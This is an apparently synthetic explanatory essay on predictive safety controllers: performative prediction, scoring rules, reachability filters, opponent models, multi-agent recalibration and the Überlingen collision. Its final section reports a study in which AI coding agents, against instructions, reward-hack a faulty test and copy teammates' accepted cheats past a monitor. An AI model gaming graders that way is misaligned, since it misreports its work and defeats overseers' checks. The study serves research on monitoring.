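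For example, suppose a junction stays clear only if at least 50 of its 100 regular drivers hold back. A driver who trusts the forecast holds back only if it says exactly 49 others will, because otherwise the driver's choice doesn't affect whether the junction stays clear. If the forecast names 50 drivers, each of them sees 49 others named and holds back. The remaining drivers see 50 named and drive on, so the forecast comes true and the junction stays clear.

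If the forecast is that 60 drivers will hold back, everyone expects at least 59 others to do so and drives on. If the forecast is 30, everyone expects the junction to block anyway and also drives on. In both cases, retraining then produces the forecast that nobody will hold back, which comes true in every later round. A forecast of 49 works once, because the other 51 drivers hold back, but the retrained forecast is that those 51 will hold back, and then nobody does. Only a first forecast of exactly 50 leads to lasting success. If all 101 possible numbers are equally likely, retraining ends in failure 99% of the time. Góis and colleagues prove more generally that the probability of retraining reaching zero cooperation within two rounds approaches 1 as the group grows.

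A forecast that the right 50 drivers will hold back and a forecast that nobody will are both perfectly accurate, so maximizing accuracy does not favor the first. The 99% failure rate depends on drivers trusting the forecast completely, calculating exactly and all responding at once. Real drivers would respond more gradually. But in simulations of a 20-member network whose members trusted the forecaster less after it was wrong, training for accuracy still produced very little cooperation unless the required share was 30% or less.

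Sometimes no accurate forecast leads to a good outcome. Suppose three people stand in a row, and each one's group consists of that person and their immediate neighbors. A group succeeds if at least two thirds of its members cooperate. The groups at the ends have two members each, so they succeed only if all three people cooperate. But if the two people at the ends cooperate, the middle person's group succeeds anyway, so the middle person has no reason to cooperate. The only forecast that comes true is that nobody cooperates. Góis and colleagues trained forecasters to improve the group's welfare instead of accuracy, and cooperation rose while accuracy fell. This training requires a good model of how people respond, and misleading people on purpose raises an ethical problem that the paper discusses but doesn't settle.

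### Scoring predictors against each other

A forecaster that takes its own influence into account can also cause harm. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that, under mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score almost never comes true as stated. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one group of patients, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. The forecast with the best score is exactly 70%, which is 20 points too low. Any higher forecast triggers the extra care and is then at least 50 points too high. The best-scoring forecast therefore leaves these patients without care that would save most of them.

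The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, and choose the better option. But the forecaster can still influence that choice by lying. Hudson illustrates this with a choice between two actions, which could be two driving styles. Suppose a company wants as many pedestrians as possible to wait for its car, and 50% wait with style A but only 25% with style B. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the forecaster is honest, the company chooses A and the forecaster's expected score is −0.69. If it claims that only 20% would wait with A, the company chooses B, whose outcomes are easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56.

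Hudson's remedy is to use two forecasters and give each its own score minus the other's. For each style, the company uses the more favorable of the two forecasts. If both forecasters claim 20% for A, their scores cancel out. Either can then do better by giving the true figure of 50%. The company then chooses A, and the honest forecaster's own score is −0.69 while the other's is −0.92, a net gain of 0.22 for the honest one. A style that is easier to predict gives neither forecaster an advantage, because it raises both scores equally. Hudson proves that the company picks its preferred action in every equilibrium, and that only zero-sum scoring of this kind can achieve this if the scoring rule treats all outcomes alike.

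The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. Hudson's experiments relaxed this assumption slightly by using two different predictions from one model, in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Joint scoring kept the forecasts accurate for all actions. Without joint scoring, accuracy improved for the chosen action but fell overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving earlier.

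For a safety controller, the method would remove a forecaster's incentive to favor a driving style that makes people predictable. It would not fix the retraining problem at the junction by itself, because the forecaster there has no incentive to cause failure and only copies the last round. The company would have to ask for a forecast of the long-run outcome under each controller and use those forecasts to choose one. It can score only the forecasts for the controller it deploys, so it may never learn how people would have responded to the others.

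### Judging a controller by harm

A model can become more accurate after deployment because its use harms people, so accuracy alone can't show whether the deployment worked. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a cancer center that limits radiotherapy to patients with a good chance of surviving six months. A model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumors respond better to it. Suppose 60% of patients with slow-growing tumors survive with or without treatment, while 40% of those with fast-growing tumors survive with it and only 20% without it. Deploying the model widens the survival gap between the groups from 20 to 40 percentage points, and the model gets better at telling them apart because some patients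 die who would have lived with treatment.

The stop-sign outcomes show the same problem, because forecasts can be equally accurate in the most dangerous outcome and the safest one. When the machine always yields, everyone pushes, so a forecaster can be right every time, but the risk is highest, at 0.00109. In the mixed equilibrium, the best guess is that a person will yield, which is right only 74% of the time, but the risk is lower, at 0.00095. In the steered outcome, forecasts are again always right, and the risk is lowest, at 0.00086.

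Engineers can compare controllers by harm in five steps:

1. Define harm before looking at the forecasts. The measure should include injuries, weighted by severity, and the risk and delay that the controller imposes on other people. *Agentic Digital Twins* (2026) gives a toy example of traffic routing in which the stable setting has the lowest cost by the system's own measure but could be poor by others.
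2. List the outcomes in which behavior could settle. Engineers can run simulations from several starting points, including one in which most people already push. If behavior keeps cycling instead of settling, engineers should average the harm over the whole cycle.
3. Calculate the harm in each outcome, and the harm on the way there. At the stop sign, the second part could cancel the benefit of steering for months.
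4. Determine which outcome today's behavior would lead to, and how large a disturbance would tip it into another.
5. Reject the controller if it could plausibly reach an outcome whose harm exceeds the limit, even if its forecasts there would be perfect.

Measuring the harm directly takes a lot of data. Telling a crash risk of 0.00109 from one of 0.00086, with a 5% chance of error either way, takes about 400,000 independent encounters with each controller. Near misses are more common and would give an answer sooner, but engineers would first have to check that they lead to crashes equally often in both outcomes. The rates could differ because people who have learned to push in front of a car may have many near misses but expect most of them.

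## Choosing between a model of the others and a worst-case bound

Recalibration relies on past behavior, so it can lag behind what people learn next. Engineers can instead prepare for everything the other agents are physically able to do, which gives a worst-case guarantee. Or they can build an opponent model, a description of how another agent chooses its actions, and plan around the reactions it predicts. The worst-case guarantee holds however people adapt, but it may leave the machine almost no room to move. An opponent model gives the machine more room, but it can become wrong when people change their behavior.

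### Safety as a pursuit game

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a standard method for computing a worst-case guarantee. It treats an encounter as a game between a machine that tries to avoid a collision and an opponent that tries to cause one. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. The calculation finds every starting position from which the second aircraft could get within five miles of the first, however well the first one flies. The remaining positions form the safe set.

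Each state x of the game gets a value V(x), the smallest margin that will occur if both sides play as well as they can. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, writes the rule for discrete time steps as

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(next state) },

where u is the machine's action, d is the opponent's action, and g(x) is the current margin, which is negative if the machine has already failed. The safe set contains the states whose value is zero or more.

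Engineers can work out the values backward from the end of the game. Suppose a delivery robot can back away at 1 m/s, a person can run at 3 m/s, and the two must stay 1 m apart. With no time left, a gap of 1 m is enough. The person can close the gap by 2 m every second, so the robot needs 3 m with one second left, 5 m with two seconds left and 11 m with five. Without a time limit, no gap is safe, because a faster person can eventually catch the robot. Engineers can still get a usable safe set by counting contact as a failure only while the robot is moving.

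For example, suppose a car can brake at 5 m/s² but can't swerve, and nobody on foot moves faster than 3 m/s. A pedestrian 6 m from the car's path needs at least two seconds to reach it, and the car can stop from 10 m/s in that time. More generally, when the pedestrian is s meters from the path, the car's speed limit is 5s/3 m/s. A safety filter lets any controller drive the car below that limit, and overrides the controller with full braking at the limit. If the pedestrian runs toward the road at 3 m/s, the limit falls by 5 m/s every second, so full braking is enough to keep the car within it.

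The filter can act early because its calculation looks ahead. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) compares a reachability filter with a distance-only rule on a robot arm with a fixed obstacle. The reachability filter began correcting the arm's path 0.9 to 2.1 seconds before the closest approach, while the distance rule began about 0.1 seconds before. Both avoided a collision, but the arm moved more jerkily under the distance rule.

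### What adaptation can't break

The calculation gives the opponent an unrealistic advantage. As Bansal and colleagues explain, the opponent can adjust its action to the machine's current command at every instant. Even a pedestrian who has studied the car for years has no greater advantage. The guarantee also uses no data on how people usually behave, so a change in their habits can't make it out of date.

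A worst-case bound does depend on the assumed physical limits. In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) describe these limits as part of the operational design domain, the conditions and behavior under which engineers expect a system to operate safely. For aircraft, the domain includes limits on each plane's thrust. In the car example, a scooter approaching at 8 m/s from 6 m away would reduce the car's maximum safe speed to 3.75 m/s, compared with 10 m/s for an ordinary pedestrian. If a wet road halves the car's braking, the maximum for the pedestrian drops to 5 m/s.

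Computing the safe set exactly is feasible only for small problems. With 100 grid points for each quantity that describes the situation, four quantities give 100 million states, and 18 give 10³⁶. Hu puts the practical limit at about seven quantities. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) adds that each grid solution applies only to the environment it was computed for.

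For larger problems, engineers train a neural network to approximate the values, but the guarantee doesn't cover the approximation. In one experiment described below, a controller trained against a worst-case opponent still collided in 1.4% of runs. A company that uses such a network should therefore test it as thoroughly as any other controller.

### The freezing robot problem

Under the assumptions of the car example, a car could drive at only 12 km/h past people standing 2 m from its path, and at only 6 km/h, close to walking speed, if they stood 1 m away. People could also stop the car by walking toward it. The guarantee would still hold, but the car might never reach its destination.

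*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described the freezing robot problem for planners that use forecasts. A worst-case bound usually freezes a robot sooner, because it has to cover everything people are physically able to do, which is far more than any reasonable forecast would include.

One cause is that forecasts become less certain further ahead. If a planner assumes that people keep their current speed but allows for random changes, the region each person might occupy grows at every step until these regions fill the room. Better forecasts of individuals don't fix this, because the planner still leaves out people's willingness to make room. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes a cafeteria run in which a robot with this kind of planner tried to go around everyone and hit a wall.

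Trautman's remedy is to forecast everyone's movements jointly, including the robot's. The forecast gives a low probability to any combination of paths that come too close together, so the predicted paths bend around one another. The robot then follows its own path in that forecast. Trautman tested several planners over 488 runs in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. At densities near one person per square meter, the best cooperative planner performed about as well as a human operating the robot remotely. A planner that didn't model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

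This is good evidence that ignoring people's reactions can make a robot less safe as well as slower. But the diners were responding to an unfamiliar robot, and they might move aside less readily once they learned that it depended on them to do so.

### Planning around a reaction, and shaping it

An opponent model can let a car complete merges that a worst-case filter would abort. Bajcsy's lecture *Safety & Uncertainty in Human-Robot Interaction* shows such a filter aborting a merge because the driver in the next lane could cut the car off, even if that driver would yield. A planner with an opponent model can predict how the driver would respond if the car moved over slightly. If the model gives a 90% chance that the driver slows down, the car can move over a little, check whether the driver slows, and complete the merge only if the driver does. In the other 10% of cases, the car loses a few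 seconds, provided it can still return to its lane.

The calculation becomes harder when many agents react to one another. Chiva Gil, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Awareness For Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination*, note that the cost of planning everyone's movements as a game grows exponentially with the number of agents. Their cheaper method has the robot apply its forecaster to itself, to estimate what others expect it to do. The robot then minimizes

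cost of the plan + λ × (difference between the plan and the forecast),

where λ sets how much predictability matters. If the forecaster has learned from ordinary traffic, this keeps the robot's driving close to what people are used to, which should also reduce how much they change their behavior. The robot drove more safely in tests on recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, but recordings can't show how living drivers would adapt to it.

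A machine can also account for how its behavior affects what others learn. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen et al., 2018) proposes a method for this. An ordinary learner adjusts its strategy θ₁ to increase its payoff V₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating the other's strategy θ₂ as fixed. The paper's learner instead increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the other's next learning step, which depends on θ₁. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two such learners came to cooperate by copying each other's last move, while ordinary learners mostly failed to cooperate.

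The policy from the previous section that steers people toward yielding at a stop sign has a similar purpose. Both methods depend on correct assumptions about what the other agent is trying to achieve and how it learns. Those assumptions are easier to check for a computer program than for a pedestrian.

### Why more data may not produce a correct model

Continued learning does not guarantee that an opponent model will become accurate. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, gives a simple reason why no forecaster can be accurate against everyone. As in the earlier warning example, a person could cross whenever the forecast chance of crossing is 50% or less and wait whenever it is higher. Any forecast would then be wrong by at least 50 percentage points, however much data the forecaster had.

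That person is behaving perversely, so Nachbar also considers players who only want to do well for themselves. The main theorem applies under these conditions:

- Two players repeat the same game forever. They know the payoffs and value later payoffs less than earlier ones.
- Each starts with a belief about the other's whole strategy, plays a best response to it, and updates the belief by Bayes' rule.
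- Neither player has a weakly dominant strategy, one that is always at least as good as any alternative.
- The players are impatient enough. Matching pennies, rock–paper–scissors and some other games don't need this condition.
- Each player has a set of "conventional" strategies, and the sets are neutral. They don't depend on the payoffs, they treat players and actions alike, and they don't shrink when a player gains more actions. They include trivial variants of each strategy, such as one with two actions swapped, and a nonrandom version of every random strategy.

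The conventional strategies could be, for example, all those that depend only on the last ten rounds. By the theorem, if both players' beliefs let them learn to predict any conventional strategy, at least one of them does best by playing an unconventional one, which the other may be unable to predict.

The argument is easiest to follow in matching pennies, where Ann wins if two coins match and Bob wins if they differ. Suppose Ann's best response is a nonrandom conventional strategy. Bob has a strategy that beats it in every round, and neutrality ensures that at least one such strategy is conventional for him. If Ann could learn to predict that strategy, she would foresee losing every round and change her play. So her original strategy can be a best response only if her beliefs practically rule out Bob's winning strategy, which prevents her from learning to predict it.

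Foster and Young (2001) reach a stronger conclusion in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*. In some very simple games where players are uncertain about each other's payoffs, perfectly rational players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. When a player acts on a prediction, the opponent can see the action and may change its behavior in response, making the prediction wrong.

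Forecasting pedestrians may still work despite these results. Nachbar points out that the theorem shows only that nobody can rule out failure, not that failure is likely. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) generalizes the result, still under conditions of this kind. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) shows that players need only be able to learn optimal play, not every possible strategy. This makes it possible to learn an equilibrium in an important class of games that includes coordination games.

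Two people deciding which side to pass each other on are playing a coordination game, since both benefit from being predictable. Engineers therefore have more reason to trust a learned model of them than of a thief trying to corner a delivery robot, who benefits from being unpredictable. They can't assume in either case that collecting more data will make the model correct.

### How much to bet on a model

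Rock–paper–scissors shows the risk of relying on a model that may be wrong. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Choosing each move at random with probability 1/3 scores an average of 0 against any opponent, and no other strategy guarantees as much.

Suppose a player believes the opponent chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper then earns an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round. If the player chooses paper with probability λ and otherwise picks among the three moves at random, the average gain is 0.25λ if the belief is right. If the opponent switches to scissors, the average loss is λ. With λ = 0.2, the player gains 0.05 or loses 0.2. Whatever λ is, the bet is worthwhile only if the belief is at least 80% likely to be right.

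Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, offer a better way to hedge, which they call a restricted Nash response. The player assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and is otherwise free to play whatever works best against the player. The player then computes an equilibrium of that game. In this example, the result depends on p:

| Trust in the model, p | Strategy | Gain if the model is right | Largest average loss |
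|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 to 8/9 | Paper two thirds, rock one third | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The middle strategy keeps two thirds of the possible gain but only a third of the possible loss. It is also better than adding weight to paper in the equal mix. With λ = 1/3, that approach risks the same 0.33 but gains only 0.08, because it still sometimes plays scissors, the worst move against this opponent. Johanson and colleagues found a similar advantage in poker, where giving up a little profit against the modeled opponent greatly reduced what a well-prepared opponent could win.

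According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2012), a player can exploit a model of the opponent without giving up the guaranteed average by risking only what the opponent's mistakes have already provided. In ordinary rock–paper–scissors, the player has nothing to risk, because every move earns the opponent an average of 0 against an equal mix of the three moves. If the game had a fourth move that lost to the other three, an opponent who chose it would give the player a gain of 1, which the player could later risk. Lucky wins don't add to what the player can risk, because the player was equally likely to lose.

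A restricted Nash response suits a safety controller better than safe exploitation does, because safe exploitation protects an average and so lets earlier gains offset later losses. On a road, earlier encounters with drivers who yielded don't make up for a later collision.

The break-even calculation also shows that a model must be very accurate to be worth relying on when a mistake means a crash. If relying on a driver to yield saves 5 seconds, and the engineers count a collision as equivalent to losing a million seconds, the model has to be right at least 99.9995% of the time. By the zero-failure calculation used earlier for a frozen controller, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 600,000 independent encounters without a failure. The requirement is much weaker if the car can still avoid a collision when the driver doesn't yield.

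### SLIDE: influence with a backup

SLIDE is a controller that tries to use people's reactions only when it has a safe backup. Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, tested it in a simulation where a robot arm and a human arm reach for two mugs and two bottles on a table. The person prefers not to reach for the same kind of object as the robot, so a robot that reaches for a bottle can cause the person to switch to a mug.

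A neural network first learns to predict the person's next second of movement from the robot's plan for the next two seconds. It gives several possible reactions and their probabilities. SLIDE discards the unlikely ones and keeps the range of actions that the others cover. The robot then learns to play a reach-avoid game, in which it tries to reach an object without colliding while a simulated opponent chooses the worst actions from that range. The game also includes the robot's current beliefs about the person, so the robot can plan for how those beliefs will change.

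Pandya and colleagues ran 1,000 trials for each combination of controller and person:

| Controller and simulated person | Collisions | Task completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Worst-case opponent | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Forecast that ignores the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |
| SLIDE, person who never switches | 1.8% | 98.1% | 2.0 s |
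| SLIDE, person who wants the robot's object | 3.8% | 96.2% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE was 27% faster than the worst-case controller. It had 19 collisions and the worst-case controller had 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The worst-case controller ran out of time in only 1.6% of trials, so freezing was a minor problem here and the main benefit of the model was speed.

The last two rows are the closest this experiment comes to testing adaptation. If people learned to ignore the robot's attempts to influence them, SLIDE would apparently remain about as safe. It typically tries to make the person switch, detects that this isn't working, and chooses another object. If people learned to go for whatever object the robot was targeting, collisions would double. Pandya and colleagues didn't report how the worst-case controller performed against that person, so we can't tell from the table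 how many of the extra collisions came from relying on the model.

The model also helped least when the person was reacting. On average, it reduced the range of actions the robot had to prepare for from 20 units to about 8, compared with about 12.5 for the forecast that ignored the robot's plan. Around the times the person switched objects, the two ranges were nearly equal, at about 13 and 14. The robot therefore kept a wide margin when the person was hardest to predict, which is reassuring for safety. But the person's rule for switching was simple and fixed, and no real people took part.

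### Filters that adjust their assumptions during an encounter

A filter can start with cautious assumptions and relax them as it learns about the other agent. *Deception Game* (2023) introduced a filter of this kind, the belief-space safety filter, which Hu's paper develops further. In Hu's example, a car meets someone crossing the road who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider. A pedestrian crosses at up to 2 m/s, and a rider at up to 8 m/s. The car updates the probability of each type from the person's movements and ignores a type once its probability falls below 20%. Ruling out the Segway cuts the distance the person could cover in two seconds from 16 m to 4 m.

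Hu reports 1,000 simulated encounters with an opponent trained to cause accidents. With the belief-space filter, the car stayed on the road and avoided a collision in 94.3% of runs, and finished within ten seconds in 99.8%. With a worst-case filter that didn't learn about the person, those figures were 77.7% and 37.6%. A perfect worst-case filter would be at least as safe as the belief-space filter from any starting point where safety was possible. But these filters were neural networks, and the worst-case one probably had a harder problem to learn because it had to prepare for a Segway every time.

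The opponent also learned to hide its type from the car by moving in ways that kept the two probabilities close to 50%. People could learn a simpler version of this, such as hesitating at the curb until a car slows down.

Hu tested the filter on 20,000 further runs to measure the danger of wrong inferences about the person. The person acted outside the range the car had inferred in 475 runs, and 338 of these (71%) were unsafe. Only 100 of the other 19,525 runs (0.5%) were unsafe. Wrong inferences were therefore a much bigger problem than the filter itself.

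Hu's remedy is a classifier that recognizes, at the start of an encounter, situations in which the car is likely to misjudge the person. In those situations, the car gives control to a human driver or uses a more cautious filter. Among the remaining situations, the certified safety level rose from 97.34% to 99.21%. The certificate applies only to the one opponent in Hu's tests. Like the standard conformal design, it also assumes that the filter does not change how others behave, and Hu acknowledges that this assumption can fail. Hu reasonably argues that ordinary people are usually less dangerous than a trained attacker, but people who keep adapting could still find tactics that this attacker missed.

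Bajcsy's lecture describes a related filter that monitors how well its opponent model predicts people's actions. While people act as predicted, the filter guards only against actions that are likely under the model, but when they don't, it returns to guarding against everything they could physically do.

The filter's weakness is that it becomes cautious only after a surprise. Suppose the car assigns a 90% probability to its model being reliable, and drivers yield 95% of the time if it is and half the time if it isn't. The overall chance that the next driver pushes ahead is then 9.5%. If the filter ignores actions with a probability below 10%, it doesn't guard against that driver. After one push, the probability that the model is reliable falls to 47% and the predicted chance of another push rises to 29%, so the filter guards against a second push, but the first could already have caused a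 crash.

*Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) uses a simpler signal. Its robot learns from a person's movements whether they are helping to avoid danger. Someone who hasn't noticed the robot and someone who expects it to do all the avoiding both count as "unconcerned". Grouping them is sensible within a single encounter, because the robot has to avoid them either way. Their reasons matter more when a company decides how its machines should behave over months.

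### Rules for choosing

The choice depends mainly on whether the machine can do its job under a worst-case bound, and on what happens if a prediction is wrong.

1. Compute the worst-case bound first. If a warehouse robot can do its work at a speed that lets it stop before anyone could reach its path, it doesn't need an opponent model for safety.
2. If the bound leaves too little room, try changing the machine or its surroundings before assuming more about people. In the car example, doubling the distance between pedestrians and the car's path doubles the safe speed, and so does doubling the braking.
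3. Use an opponent model freely where a mistake costs only time. The machine should keep a backup that works against anything the others can physically do, such as enough room to return to its lane during a merge.
4. Where no such backup exists, calculate how often the model has to be right, and don't rely on it unless the evidence supports that figure. A restricted Nash response can reduce the possible loss, but engineers still have to justify the value of p.
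5. Be more skeptical of the model when people gain by being unpredictable or by making the machine give way. Accurate forecasts in the past are weak evidence here, because people may not yet have had a reason to change.
6. Test the model with people who ignore the machine's attempts to influence them and with people who do the opposite of what it expects. Run the worst-case controller against the same people, so that the comparison shows how much danger the model adds.
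7. Switch to the worst-case bound when predictions start to fail, and do so while the machine can still stay inside the safe set. If it can only detect a failed prediction after leaving that set, the fallback comes too late.

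## When the other agents are machines that learn

A pedestrian may take weeks to get used to a new car, while another company can release an update that changes overnight how all its delivery robots or cars respond. But machines can broadcast a version number, so engineers who log it know when to retest the controller.

Copies of one program also adapt together. People misjudge a car's braking threshold by different amounts, so a small change in the threshold affects only a few of them at a time. A thousand robots that run the same software share one estimate, so all of them may change their behavior at once if the car's engineers move the threshold past it. Sensitivity measured by total variation then has no upper limit.

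Results from tests against copies of a robot also apply only to the version tested. Even if a controller gets through 299 encounters with that version without a failure, the next version could behave differently in every encounter.

### Several controllers that recalibrate at once

The other machines may also run predictive safety controllers and recalibrate them. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory of retraining to several learners whose data depend on all the learners' models. In one example, several navigation apps forecast travel times. Drivers use the forecasts to choose routes, so the travel times each app later learns from depend on all the apps' predictions.

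A set of models is stable if each one is the best fit to the data that the whole set produces. For learner i, let εᵢ limit how far its data shift, in Wasserstein distance, per unit of change in the full list of models. With βᵢ and γᵢ as the smoothness and curvature of its loss, the combined sensitivity is

ρ = √[ (ε₁β₁/γ₁)² + (ε₂β₂/γ₂)² + … ].

If ρ is below 1, exactly one set of models is stable, and each round in which all the learners retrain multiplies the distance to it by at most ρ. The proof applies the single-learner argument to all the models stacked into one list. If each loss depends only on the learner's own model, the companies don't have to share anything, because each retrains on its own data. But the condition gets stricter as more learners join. With four equally sensitive learners, each one's ratio must be below 0.5, and with 25 it must be below 0.2.

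Narang and colleagues distinguish this outcome from a Nash equilibrium, in which each learner also accounts for how its own model changes its data. They leave open which of the two is closer to the best collective outcome.

Suppose two companies' cars meet every day, and each car needs a margin of 0.8 m plus s times the other's margin, because a car that makes wider detours is harder to predict. Both companies start with no margin and recalibrate at the same time. Both margins follow the same path as the single car's radius in the earlier example. They settle at 1.6 m if s = 0.5 and grow without limit if s = 1.2. Each company finds that its last margin was too small and widens it, which makes the other company's margin too small.

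If each company fits its margin by squared error, ρ is s√2, or 0.71 at s = 0.5. At s = 0.8, ρ is 1.13, so the theorem no longer applies, but the margins still settle, at 4 m. The theorem's condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

At s = 1.2, one company could stop the growth by freezing its margin, say at 1 m. The other company would then need a margin of 2 m and could stay there. But the first company's cars would need 3.2 m, so only the second company's guarantee would hold.

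Tests with two cars can miss a problem that appears with five. Suppose each car needs a margin of 0.8 m plus 0.3 times the sum of the other cars' margins. With two cars, each margin settles at 1.14 m, with three at 2 m and with four at 8 m. With five, the margins grow without limit.

Smoothing is also less reliable with two controllers. A single controller can stabilize its radius under any negative response by moving only part of the way to each recomputed value. With two controllers and s = −1.2, equal margins of 0.364 m remain unchanged, but if both companies move halfway each round, any difference between their margins grows by 10% per round. A difference of 1 cm exceeds half a meter after about 40 rounds. Eventually one car has a margin of 0.8 m and the other has none, so one company's cars make all the room even though both coverage targets are met. Binny and Dixit's three simulated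 vehicles, which also recalibrated together, began to oscillate again after passing their stopping test.

A trial can measure the wrong slope here too. In the two-car case with s = 0.5, suppose the first company raises its margin by 0.2 m. Its own data don't change until the second company recalibrates and adds 0.1 m, after which the first company needs another 0.05 m. The measured slope is zero if the trial ends before the second company's next release and 0.25 if it ends afterward.

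Farina and Perdomo extend their result on mixtures of past models to several learners, which removes the limit on sensitivity. As with one learner, a stable mixture can still include models that fail often.

### How precisely the stable margins can be known

Companies recalibrate on finite samples, so each one's sampling error also affects the other's next dataset. In *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026) prove that if the combined sensitivity is below 1 and some smoothness conditions hold, the retrained models are approximately normally distributed around the models that unlimited data would have given. The spread in each round includes errors carried over from all earlier rounds. Engineers can use this result to put a confidence interval around a margin.

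In the two-car example, suppose sampling alone gives each recomputed margin a standard error of 0.10 m. After many rounds, the standard error is 0.10/√(1 − s²), which is 0.12 m at s = 0.5 and about twice that, 0.23 m, at s = 0.9. An interval based on these standard errors doesn't account for failures of the theory's assumptions, such as when a response jumps at a threshold.

The same paper also estimates Nash equilibria by fitting a model of how the data respond and computing the equilibrium from that model. This requires more assumptions than retraining, but the method still works when the response model is slightly wrong.

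### Agreeing on a maneuver instead of predicting one

Machines that can communicate don't always have to predict each other. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft by their radio replies. If two equipped aircraft are about to come too close, their units exchange messages and choose opposite maneuvers, so that one crew hears a "climb" instruction, or resolution advisory, and the other hears "descend". Neither unit has to predict which way the other crew will go, so neither relies on a record of past choices that could go out of date.

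The agreement works only if both crews follow it. On July 1, 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. The collision killed 71 people, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigators. TCAS had told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. At almost the same moment, an air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. According to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008), the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both planes descended. In the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives' timeline, the planes collided 36 seconds after the Boeing's crew received its advisory at 21:34:56.

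MiGFlug's *Überlingen* quotes the investigators' conclusion that the collision would not have occurred if both crews had obeyed TCAS. But the rules had not made clear that they should. The pilots' guide called TCAS a "back-up" to air traffic control, so a crew could reasonably think the controller came first. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators also criticized ambiguous international regulations and the company that ran the control center. In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization ruled that a TCAS resolution advisory takes precedence over a controller's instruction.

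Coordination can make a disobedient agent more dangerous. If two crews each chose to climb or descend at random, they would go the same way half the time. If TCAS assigns them opposite directions and exactly one crew does the reverse, they always go the same way. If each crew independently follows its advisory 99% of the time and otherwise does the opposite, they go the same way in about 2% of encounters. Coordination is then still far better than chance, but its reliability depends on how often crews comply.

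Cars from different companies could make similar agreements about who goes first at a junction. They would need a shared protocol and a rule that the agreement overrides any conflicting command, including one from a company's own planner. Each car should also check that the other is moving as agreed and keep enough room to stop if it isn't. Pedestrians can't take part, so a car would still need a forecast of their movements or a worst-case bound on them.

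### AI agents that learn from each other's cheating

Communication can also spread bad behavior. AI agents are language models that use tools to carry out tasks, and they often read and build on one another's work. A monitor is a program that checks this work and accepts or rejects it. If engineers calibrate the monitor on agents working alone, they assume that the agents will behave the same way in a team.

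*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents running on six commercial models. Reward hacking means getting a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test, and told agents who couldn't finish the task to stop and explain why.

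Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The gap between 7% and 94% overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because the team instructions differed too. They included a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With that sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 single agents cheated. A cleaner comparison comes from an experiment in which Vaid kept the instructions the same and varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record:

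| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

When the record contained one accepted cheat, most agents cheated in all three models. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Anthropic's models aren't necessarily immune, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

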